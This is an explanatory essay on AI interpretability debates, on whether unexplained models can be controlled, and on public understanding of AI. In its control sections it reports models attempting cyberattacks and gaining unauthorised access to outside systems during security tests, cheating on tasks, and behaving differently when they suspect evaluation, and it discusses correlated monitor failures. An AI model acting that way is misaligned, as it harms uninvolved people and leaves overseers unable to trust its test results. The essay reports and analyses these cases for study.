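Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gave Cammarata more support. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", though the topics that activate it seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

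Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. So each neuron might be fairly easy to read, but explaining a single fact still involves a long list of them.

### Potts, Hilton and Nanda

MIT Technology Review also collected objections, and the Newsroom America summary reports three. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant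 update to the big picture.

Calling the claim a "hunch" was a little harsh even in October, since the retrained image networks were a real experiment. The word was fairer for language models, where Cammarata had offered a preliminary audit and promised technical results later. The November paper answers some of that criticism. Potts's other point is harder to answer, because a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons work together, which was always a large part of the problem. Cammarata told the magazine that his news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

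Nanda's team had already changed its priorities, which helps explain his reaction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues explained that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that solve particular safety problems. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction, as Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Researchers with these priorities care less about whether neurons are clean than about whether reading them leads to better tools.

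Shone and Dunlap tried to find out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons they chose by meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. These results are useful, especially because neurons need no extra training, but they fit Nanda's description, "interesting", better than the more excited reactions.

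In a reply on LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but recalled that the field had hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone saw it in use. Researchers write a neuron's description from text they have already run through the model, so the description may be accurate for all of that text and wrong for new text. The post also pointed out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' own models, whose designs are secret. Those are presumably the top models Hilton meant.

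### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both hold

Cammarata and Hilton were not measuring the same thing, so their figures don't contradict each other:

| Figure | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (OpenAI, 2023) | Neurons in GPT-2 | A short explanation captures over half of the variation in activity |
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, in a preliminary audit |
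| 99–100% (Cammarata) | Neurons in the last layer of an improved image model | "Easily interpretable" |
| Under 0.01% (Hilton) | Inner workings of top models | Hilton's estimate |

A simple illustration shows how most parts of a model could be readable while most of its answers remain unexplained. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 50 steps, and a researcher has a 90 per cent chance of being able to read each one, independently of the others. The chance of reading all 50 is

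0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. If the chance for each step were 97 per cent, it would be about 22 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and Hilton didn't reach his figure this way. Real models don't work in 50 separate steps, and difficult steps probably occur together, so more answers would be fully readable than this calculation suggests. A partial explanation can also be useful, just as a doctor can treat an infection without following every cell. But the illustration shows why "90 per cent of neurons" doesn't mean "90 per cent of what the model does".

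Someone who could read every neuron would still need to know how the neurons combine. Even in the textbook's tiny network, correct descriptions of both hidden neurons aren't enough to work out the output without the weights that combine them. A large model has billions of such weights.

Neurons are also only part of the model. Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater. If so, researchers might be able to interpret individual neurons but still struggle to interpret the information passed between layers.

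There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's inner workings there is to understand, so Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent can only be a judgement about scale. It is plausible, given how little of the computation Anthropic's researchers captured in 2025, even for the prompts they traced successfully.

### The headlines

The Chinese technology site Leiphone covered the essay the day after it appeared, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The headline begins "Overturning everything!" and describes AI as not a black box, with 99 per cent of neurons clearly visible. Cammarata's figure of 99 to 100 per cent was for the last layer of his improved image network. Most people who see "AI" in a 2026 headline think of chatbots, for which he put the share of neurons with one main job at roughly 90 per cent. A reader would therefore have thought that a result about one layer of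 a small image model applied to all of AI.

A second Chinese outlet, DeepTech深科技, used the 90 per cent figure in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) and phrased the claim about cracking the black box as a question. This was much closer to the essay, but it reported that the functions of 90 per cent of neurons could be explained, which confuses having one job with being explainable. Cammarata also counted the poles with two related jobs as understood, which would bring the total to about 97 per cent.

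In the English-language Futurism article *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, Landymore (2026) wrote that the essay had "stunned Silicon Valley". The subheading said that "industry figures" had called it a "major moment in scientific history", but the article attributes those words to one OpenAI researcher. Landymore made clear that the hopes for safer AI depended on Cammarata being right. After a summer of repeated reports about AI agents breaking out of their tests, readers very much welcomed the news that researchers might be able to see what such systems were thinking.

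IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported the disagreement in its subheading, which said Nanda thought the claim stretched "readable" too far. Its headline also described Cammarata as having "Helped Prove AI Was a Tangled Black Box". He had helped persuade people of this, but the point of his essay was that the evidence had never amounted to proof. Newsroom America had the dullest and most accurate headline of the group, which said that AI models "may be easier to understand than thought".

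These stories contradict the usual claim that even a model's creators don't understand it, but the worst of them share its main fault, which is vagueness. Readers can't tell whether "AI is not a black box" or "nobody understands AI" refers to single neurons, whole answers or how a model will behave next week.

### Goodfire's interest

Goodfire sells interpretability to other businesses, so it can benefit from saying that AI models could be understood, just as AI companies can benefit from saying that nobody understands theirs. In an interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Goodfire's staff discussed a system already in use at the Japanese company Rakuten. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested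 in Cammarata's work. Futurism had named Altman among the people who praised the essay. Futurism's readers would have had reason to discount his praise a little if they had known his company was a possible buyer.

However, the essay was not obviously marketing. Goodfire had built some of its earlier work on sparse autoencoders, the method that Cammarata now thinks is often unnecessary. For *understanding and steering llama 3*, the company trained one and used its features to change what the model wrote. Some of the best evidence for returning to neurons also comes from outside Goodfire, including from teams at Transluce and in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

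Those teams asked different questions from Cammarata, so their results don't confirm the 90 per cent figure from his audit. The inneratom-ai researchers say they will test that figure in their next study by labelling neurons themselves.

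## Does a lack of explanation mean a lack of control?

Cammarata and his critics were arguing about how much of a model researchers can explain. Many news stories go further and treat a model that nobody can explain as one that nobody controls. Axios linked the two with the word "because" in September 2026. On the same day, Mills distinguished between them, even under a headline that called AI models "unknowable", writing that the models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

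Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Nobody can explain how the model produces its answers.
2. People can control a system only if they can explain how it works.
3. Therefore nobody can control the model.

Stories usually report that developers can't explain a model's answers and therefore can't control the model. The first claim is close to true for complicated answers, though developers know their code and training methods well. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that people can't control what they can't explain, which is false as it stands.

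Directing, limiting, correcting and stopping an AI system each require different knowledge. A company that wants to stop its chatbot has to know which computers are running it. Engineers who want to limit an agent have to know which accounts and networks it can reach. An explanation of a model's internals would probably help most with correcting the model, because developers who have tried to train away an unwanted behavior want to know whether it is gone or has only stopped appearing in their tests.

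### Anaesthesia without a mechanism

In October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave ether to a surgical patient, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it. Nobody knew how it worked. Around 1900 researchers noticed that substances that dissolve more easily in oil tend to be stronger anaesthetics, and for decades most of them thought the drugs acted on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later experiments suggested that they act on proteins in those membranes instead. Researchers still can't fully explain how the drugs make a person unconscious.

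Anaesthetists learned to control the drugs by measuring their effects. Since the 1960s they have compared anaesthetic gases by the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For sevoflurane, a common modern gas, this is about 2 per cent in a middle-aged adult, and roughly 1.3 times as much keeps 95 per cent of patients still. An anaesthetist starts from figures like these, watches the patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and turns the gas up or down.

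Early anaesthesia was not very safe. In 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. Anaesthesia later became one of the safer parts of surgery, mostly through better training, equipment and monitoring, and little of that depended on knowing how anaesthetics work.

Two things made this possible. Ether is the same chemical every time, and people's bodies respond to it in much the same way, so a dose that worked on past patients will probably work on the next one. There were also a great many patients. If a treatment has a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rule of thumb:

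p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 uses without a failure, a doctor can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 uses without a failure. Rare dangers can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Doctors first described malignant hyperthermia, an inherited and sometimes fatal reaction to several anaesthetics, in 1960, more than a century after Morton's demonstration of ether.

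If the argument's second premise were always true, no anaesthetist in all that time would have had any control over ether. The example shows only that the premise is not a general rule. Whether people can control an unexplained AI model depends on whether they have something like the anaesthetist's evidence and ability to turn off the gas.

### What developers can do without an explanation

Developers have some control over models they can't fully explain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways the company checks whether its models behave as intended: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Each has limits, which OpenAI also describes, but all three can work without an understanding of the model's internals. Retraining can also work without it, as when Anthropic restored a dataset that had been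 missing from the training of an early Claude Opus 4.

Developers can also restrict who uses a model and what it can access. Bengio and colleagues recommend layers of independent safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each miss one bad action in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through. This is a concern with AI monitors. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically use one leading AI agent to monitor another, and Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way.

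Some restrictions don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on people who had nothing to do with the test, but caused no real-world harm. AISI (2026) then wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A properly sealed environment lets people control a model even when its behaviour surprises them.

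Withdrawing a model is the simplest form of control, but it works only while the developer is the one running it. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the model, and other people can more easily remove the safeguards. This would be just as true if researchers could explain the model completely.

The philosophical paper *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) uses an example to distinguish opacity from a lack of control. Security staff use a neural network to pick out possible threats on camera. It flags an unarmed person, for reasons nobody could have predicted. A member of staff looks at the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If an army puts the same network into a weapon that can fire on its own and is out of contact range, the network is no harder to explain,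 but nobody can stop the mistake.

So control can change a great deal while understanding stays the same. Wood and Rebera add that having a person in charge doesn't guarantee control either, because people trust machines too readily and some systems, such as those used in high-frequency trading, act too fast for anyone to step in. An AI agent that works through thousands of steps overnight resembles these fast systems more than a chatbot that answers one question at a time does.

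### Where the comparison with a drug breaks down

Ether has not changed since 1846, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and even a small change can matter. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Evidence about one version of a model may therefore be of little use in judging the next.

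A drug also has a narrower job than an AI model. An anaesthetist needs to know what sevoflurane does to a patient in surgery, while an AI developer has to consider anything that millions of users might ask for. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. Computer scientists can't yet promise that a model will meet a comparable threshold for a specific harmful behaviour.

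Some outside testers were also getting far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). More time would help with rare failures, as the 3/n rule shows, but the rule assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Unlike a patient's body, which responds to ether the same way whether or not the operation is part of a trial, some AI models behave differently when they identify a situation as a test.

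### Models that consider whether they are being tested

In December 2026 AISI published results from its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs in which the idea of a test never comes up, and in none of the runs in which it does. If the idea comes up in 96 per cent of tests, it will be absent from about 40 in every 1,000. The model will misbehave in about 4 of those, so the testers will report a failure rate of 0.4 per cent. In ordinary use, if the idea never came up, the rate would be 10 per cent, which is 25 times higher. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make the testers' estimate more precise but would not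 bring it closer to 10 per cent.

AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 changes its behaviour when it identifies a situation as a possible test. A model may act the same way even if it identifies the test. Researchers have to measure whether its behaviour changes, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. They looked at long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. In an experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.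 So a model may behave differently in a test because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want, and its results may make it look worse than it is.

A small experiment on a newer model had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice called it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test was measuring, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's simpler announcement did not. But a tester who relied on the Fable 5.1 results would have wrongly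 expected such a line to have little effect on Fable 5.2.

Researchers can also study this with interpretability tools, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mythos 5.2, the company had an AI investigator use such tools to review transcripts of its audits, and a second model scored the results. By those scores, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, objected that Anthropic had said little about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43 per cent to correct the audit's other results.

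Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model suspected a simulation. By contrast, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Developers would want to know which it was before giving those models more freedom.

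This is the strongest argument for the missing premise. If a model's behaviour in tests no longer reliably predicts its behaviour in use, developers lose much of what the anaesthetist had, and looking inside the model becomes more important. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its models' alignment, drew a similar conclusion in the September 2026 post that Axios quoted. He called for new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, because auditing was "starting to get really hard".

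Hubinger's "starting to get" is a warning about a trend, not a claim that auditors had already failed. It is also uncertain whether interpretability can do what he hopes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers already use it to supplement their alignment tests, but calls it "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" the techniques offer. They might improve control long before anyone can fully explain a model. A tool that reliably detected when a model suspected it was being tested would be useful even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

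### Well-understood systems that people fail to control

News stories that infer a lack of control from a lack of explanation assume, without saying so, that control requires an explanation. Some also imply that an explanation would be enough, so that the danger would pass once researchers could explain how the models work.

Understanding how a drug works does not guarantee control over its use, as opioids show. In 1973, researchers identified the receptors that opioids act on, and they understand this mechanism much better than that of anaesthetic gases. Two decades later, the United States entered an epidemic of opioid addiction and overdose. Its causes included misleading marketing, careless prescribing and weak regulation, which a better understanding of the receptors would not have fixed.

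AI companies have had failures of the same ordinary kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly, leaving it connected to the open internet. The company found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had overlooked some transcripts, so the company didn't find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

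The models' behaviour was part of the problem, and a better understanding of it might have helped. But a complete map of Claude's circuits would not have corrected the network settings or shown which transcripts Anthropic had left out. Nor would understanding a model's circuits have fixed the monitoring failure that delayed OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues list ten challenges in managing the risks of AI under four headings, only one of which is about gaps in scientific understanding. The others are information that companies keep to themselves, market failures, and the difficulty of designing and coordinating institutions. They write that even if scientists closed the gaps in understanding, governments would still lack information that developers have. A company that delays a release for more testing could still lose customers to a less careful rival.

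### What the argument can support

The argument works better with a weaker second premise. People who can't explain a system can be confident of controlling it only if they have other good evidence of how it will behave or can contain the damage when it behaves badly. Anaesthetists had such evidence, and security staff who check every alert can contain the damage. Developers of a capable agent may have neither the evidence nor a way to contain the damage if the agent behaves differently in tests, works faster than people can check and has access to real systems.

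In that case, the lack of an explanation does matter, because an explanation might have supplied the missing evidence. But this only means that developers can't show that the agent is under control. It may still behave well, and they may still be able to shut it down. Reporting that nobody can be sure a powerful technology is under control is serious, and it requires different evidence from reporting that the technology is out of control.

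Bengio and colleagues distinguish a lack of explanation from a lack of control. They use "loss of control" only for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Opacity isn't one of these conditions, though it makes the first two harder to rule out. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but they relied on evidence from before December 2025, so that judgement may be out of date. The July attack would still not meet their definition, because OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing.

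Their wording about what experts don't understand is just as careful. Each statement names something specific that people can't do, and it is possible to say what would prove it wrong:

| Subject | Wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an answer | Researchers "often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output" | A method that routinely traces ordinary answers |
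| Predicting a new model | Developers "cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge" | A record of accurate forecasts made before training |
| Guaranteeing safety | Computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" against specific harmful behaviours | A failure rate that developers can guarantee in real use |

In these statements, "often" leaves room for the rhyme and the sum that Anthropic traced, "always" for the scaling curves that developers already use, and "yet" for the possibility that the problem is temporary. The report also says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", which is as blunt as many headlines, but its more specific statements tell readers what follows from this lack of understanding.

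The "because" claim in Axios's September column needed only a small change. Axios could have written that developers can't guarantee how their AI will behave, partly because they don't fully understand it. The column's evidence supported that version, and "partly" would have allowed for the other causes of the July attack.

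## How readers understand the claim

Many readers start with the wrong idea of how AI works, and a careful word such as "partly" may not help them. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by the education researcher Punya Mishra, reports the answers from an analysis of the survey's public dataset. The largest group, 45 per cent, thought the system looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28 per cent chose the right answer, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next.

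### Databases and scripts

People who think of a chatbot as a database that someone filled or a script that someone wrote will expect the company to know what it put in, so they will find it very odd to read that even the creators don't understand their own product. They might decide that the company is incompetent or lying, or that the system was once an ordinary program and has since turned into something else. The last possibility would be alarming, but it is wrong, because developers never had a full explanation of how the system works.

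The claim is much less strange to someone who knows that developers choose the training method and an algorithm sets the model's numbers. In the same survey, 39 per cent knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought that programmers had written rules for it. Using chatbots didn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27 per cent knew that the system guesses words, and 44 per cent thought it used a database.

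The survey probably overstates the confusion a little. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they sometimes do look things up, and some people who roughly understand the process may have disliked the word "guessing". Searchlight also didn't ask what people thought of the claim that AI's creators don't understand it, so the link between picturing a chatbot as a database and being alarmed is an inference. That inference fits Amodei's remark that people outside the field are surprised and alarmed to learn how little developers understand.

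Most readers have heard of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Forty-eight per cent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022, and only 4 per cent had heard nothing about it. Pew also asked, for the first time, which technology comes to mind first when people think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. So a headline about "AI" is more likely to make people think of ChatGPT than of a killer robot. But the Searchlight results show that people can hear a lot about AI without knowing how it works.

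People also increasingly describe AI in human terms. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months and used language models to score them. Over the year, the scores for human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and those for warmth by 41 per cent. This could matter because "understand" means something different when we talk about people. If parents say they don't understand their teenage son, they usually mean that they can't tell what he wants or why he is angry, not that they can't explain how his brain works. A reader who thinks of AI as a sort of person could take the claim as a statement about hidden motives. Cheng's data don't show how many readers do.

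### A tax office that can't explain its AI

The closest thing to an experiment on the claim that AI's creators don't understand it is a study of government services. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in the UK to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each task, participants were given one of five randomly chosen descriptions. One described human staff doing the work, and another described a fast, cheap AI system. The other three also described the AI as fast and cheap but added a problem: nobody could assess how it decided, the government could no longer manage without it, or citizens could hardly challenge its decisions.

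After each description, people rated their trust in the government and their feeling of having lost control, both on scales from 1 to 7:

| Description | Trust in government | Lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to give up | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |

Compared with a description of human staff, the description of an AI that nobody could assess lowered trust by 0.55 points and raised the feeling of lost control by 1.29. That comparison mixes the effect of using AI at all with the effect of not being able to explain it. Comparing the same description with one that only praised the AI isolates the effect of the passage saying nobody could assess it. Trust was 1.05 points lower and the feeling of lost control 0.93 points higher, which are large effects for one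 paragraph of text.

The passage differs somewhat, however, from the claim that even an AI's creators don't understand it. In the tax version, people read that "no one knows exactly which criteria the AI actually uses", but also that the manufacturer refused to disclose its data and rules, supposedly to protect trade secrets, and that critics suspected the system of favouring the wealthy. A reader could easily conclude that the manufacturer understood the system and was hiding something. The bail version describes the system as opaque to the public, to defendants and "even court officials", but doesn't suggest that its developer fails to understand it. The experiment therefore combined opacity with secrecy and possible discrimination, and any of these might have caused the negative effect.

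The last three rows of the table suggest another reason for caution, because three quite different problems had almost identical effects. People may have been reacting to the story about AI becoming negative, whatever the reason. Wuttke and colleagues checked that the descriptions worked as intended in an earlier test with 301 people. Those who read about the AI that nobody could assess agreed a full point more strongly that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches decisions. That shows they took in the message, but not that this particular message caused the loss of trust.

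"Control" also had a political meaning in this study, where people rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". Someone could agree with that and still believe the tax office can switch its AI off whenever it likes. The result is good evidence that people feel less in charge of their own lives when officials rely on a system nobody can explain, but it doesn't show much about whether they think the system is out of its makers' control.

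### Adding an explanation to a warning

A recent experiment suggests that replacing vague claims about AI with fuller explanations may help people less than one would hope. For *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 US adults for a study of chatbots and health information. A comparison group of 116 people saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. The researchers varied whether the cards covered general or health-related risks, and whether other cards came first to explain the mechanism, for instance that a model produces text from probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace.

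Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot and rated their trust in such systems from 1 to 5. The average was 3.13 for people who had seen only the disclaimer and 2.73 for people who had read the cards. The effect size, d, was −0.45, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the disclaimer group would be more trusting than a random person from the other group about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

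The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people wrote that they would now be more careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One wrote that the unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

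Explaining the mechanism added little or nothing. Trust was slightly lower among people who had read the explanation (d = −0.21), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main test (p = 0.071) and narrowly reached it in a backup test. The effect on confidence was close to zero (d = −0.06, p = 0.773). Cards about health risks did lower trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26). Readers deciding how far to trust a system may find it more useful to know where it goes wrong than why it does.

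This finding counts against the idea that journalists could solve the problem by adding a paragraph on how neural networks work. But the study measured confidence, and more confidence isn't always better. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most certain about when to rely on them. Reading the cards brought people with little knowledge closer to the better-informed on both measures, so their loss of confidence may have been an improvement. This analysis was exploratory, though, and Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions.

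Their participants' comments also show how readers can take away more than a text contains. One person saw an example in which a chatbot mentioned the user's age, and concluded that "it's collecting data unknowingly". Another took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could pull up a real person's medical records. These individual comments can't show how common such inferences are, but the people who made them had just read short, fairly careful descriptions with examples, which is more than a headline provides.

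### Would people rather have an explanation or a right answer?

Stories that use the creators claim assume that readers care whether anyone can explain an AI system, and they do, up to a point. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In three of them, people read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that someone could explain the system's decisions in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.70 in a representative US sample and 3.68 in a British one. People rated explanations most important for uses such as reviewing parole and least important for organising photographs. In a later study, people still thought explanations were important when told that the system was right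 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then asked 1,344 Americans to choose between accuracy and explainability using a slider. At one end was a "completely accurate" AI that nobody could explain, and at the other was a "completely explainable" AI that was "not at all accurate". On average, people moved the slider towards accuracy. They moved it slightly further when the stakes were high, the same situations in which they had said explanations were most important.

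The preference for accuracy was clear but not strong, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. The slider also made the choice rather easy, because a system that is always right is useful even if nobody can explain it, while an explanation of a system that is always wrong is worth very little. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy to participants as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

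Other people have answered differently when asked about particular services. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports that citizens serving as jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in healthcare, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in other fields. They thought explanations could help people find biases in a system and improve their own chances next time. This difference makes sense, because a rejected job applicant can act on an explanation, while a patient with a correct diagnosis may have less need to know how the machine reached it.

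These results suggest that many readers would want an error rate as well as, or even instead of, an account of what nobody can explain. In 2017, Knight told his readers what nobody could explain about Deep Patient but gave no error rate, although its makers had published accuracy figures.

A willingness to accept unexplained systems can also help people who want to avoid blame. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccine programme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed "a very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

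### The appeal of magic

The claim that nobody understands AI could make it more appealing to people who know little about it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in seven studies that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally keener to use it. They attribute this to AI seeming more magical to these people. If a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may feel awe because they think it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows more will recognise that it is matching patterns.

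In one of the studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test of AI knowledge and then rated AI. For every extra correct answer, they rated AI 0.13 points less magical on average, and reported 0.14 points less awe and 0.09 points less fear of what it would do to humanity. People who knew less were also slightly more interested in using AI, despite fearing it more. They thought AI was less capable, so they weren't simply overrating what it could do.

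This suggests that uncertainty frames may do more than frighten people. Readers who already find AI magical might find it more so after reading that its makers don't understand it. Campolo and Crawford worried about this combination of mystery and power, and Tully and colleagues provide some evidence that it attracts customers. They warn companies that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. But they measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them about it, so their studies can't show that explaining AI would reduce its appeal. They also didn't test how people respond to the claim that AI's creators don't understand it.

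The effect also depends on the task. When Tully and colleagues asked about tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as doing calculations, people who knew more about AI were keener on it. News stories about what nobody understands are usually about activities that do seem to need them, such as writing, conversation and apparent scheming.

### Uncertainty with and without numbers

Research on how people react to uncertainty in the news is much older than research on chatbots. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, experts and journalists have long assumed that admitting uncertainty confuses people and undermines their trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in five experiments,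 one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a statistic, such as a change in unemployment, either on its own, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain.

People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* says that expressing uncertainty in numbers is "fine", because people become less sure of the figure without losing trust in whoever provided it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, and again found that a numerical range had little effect on trust.

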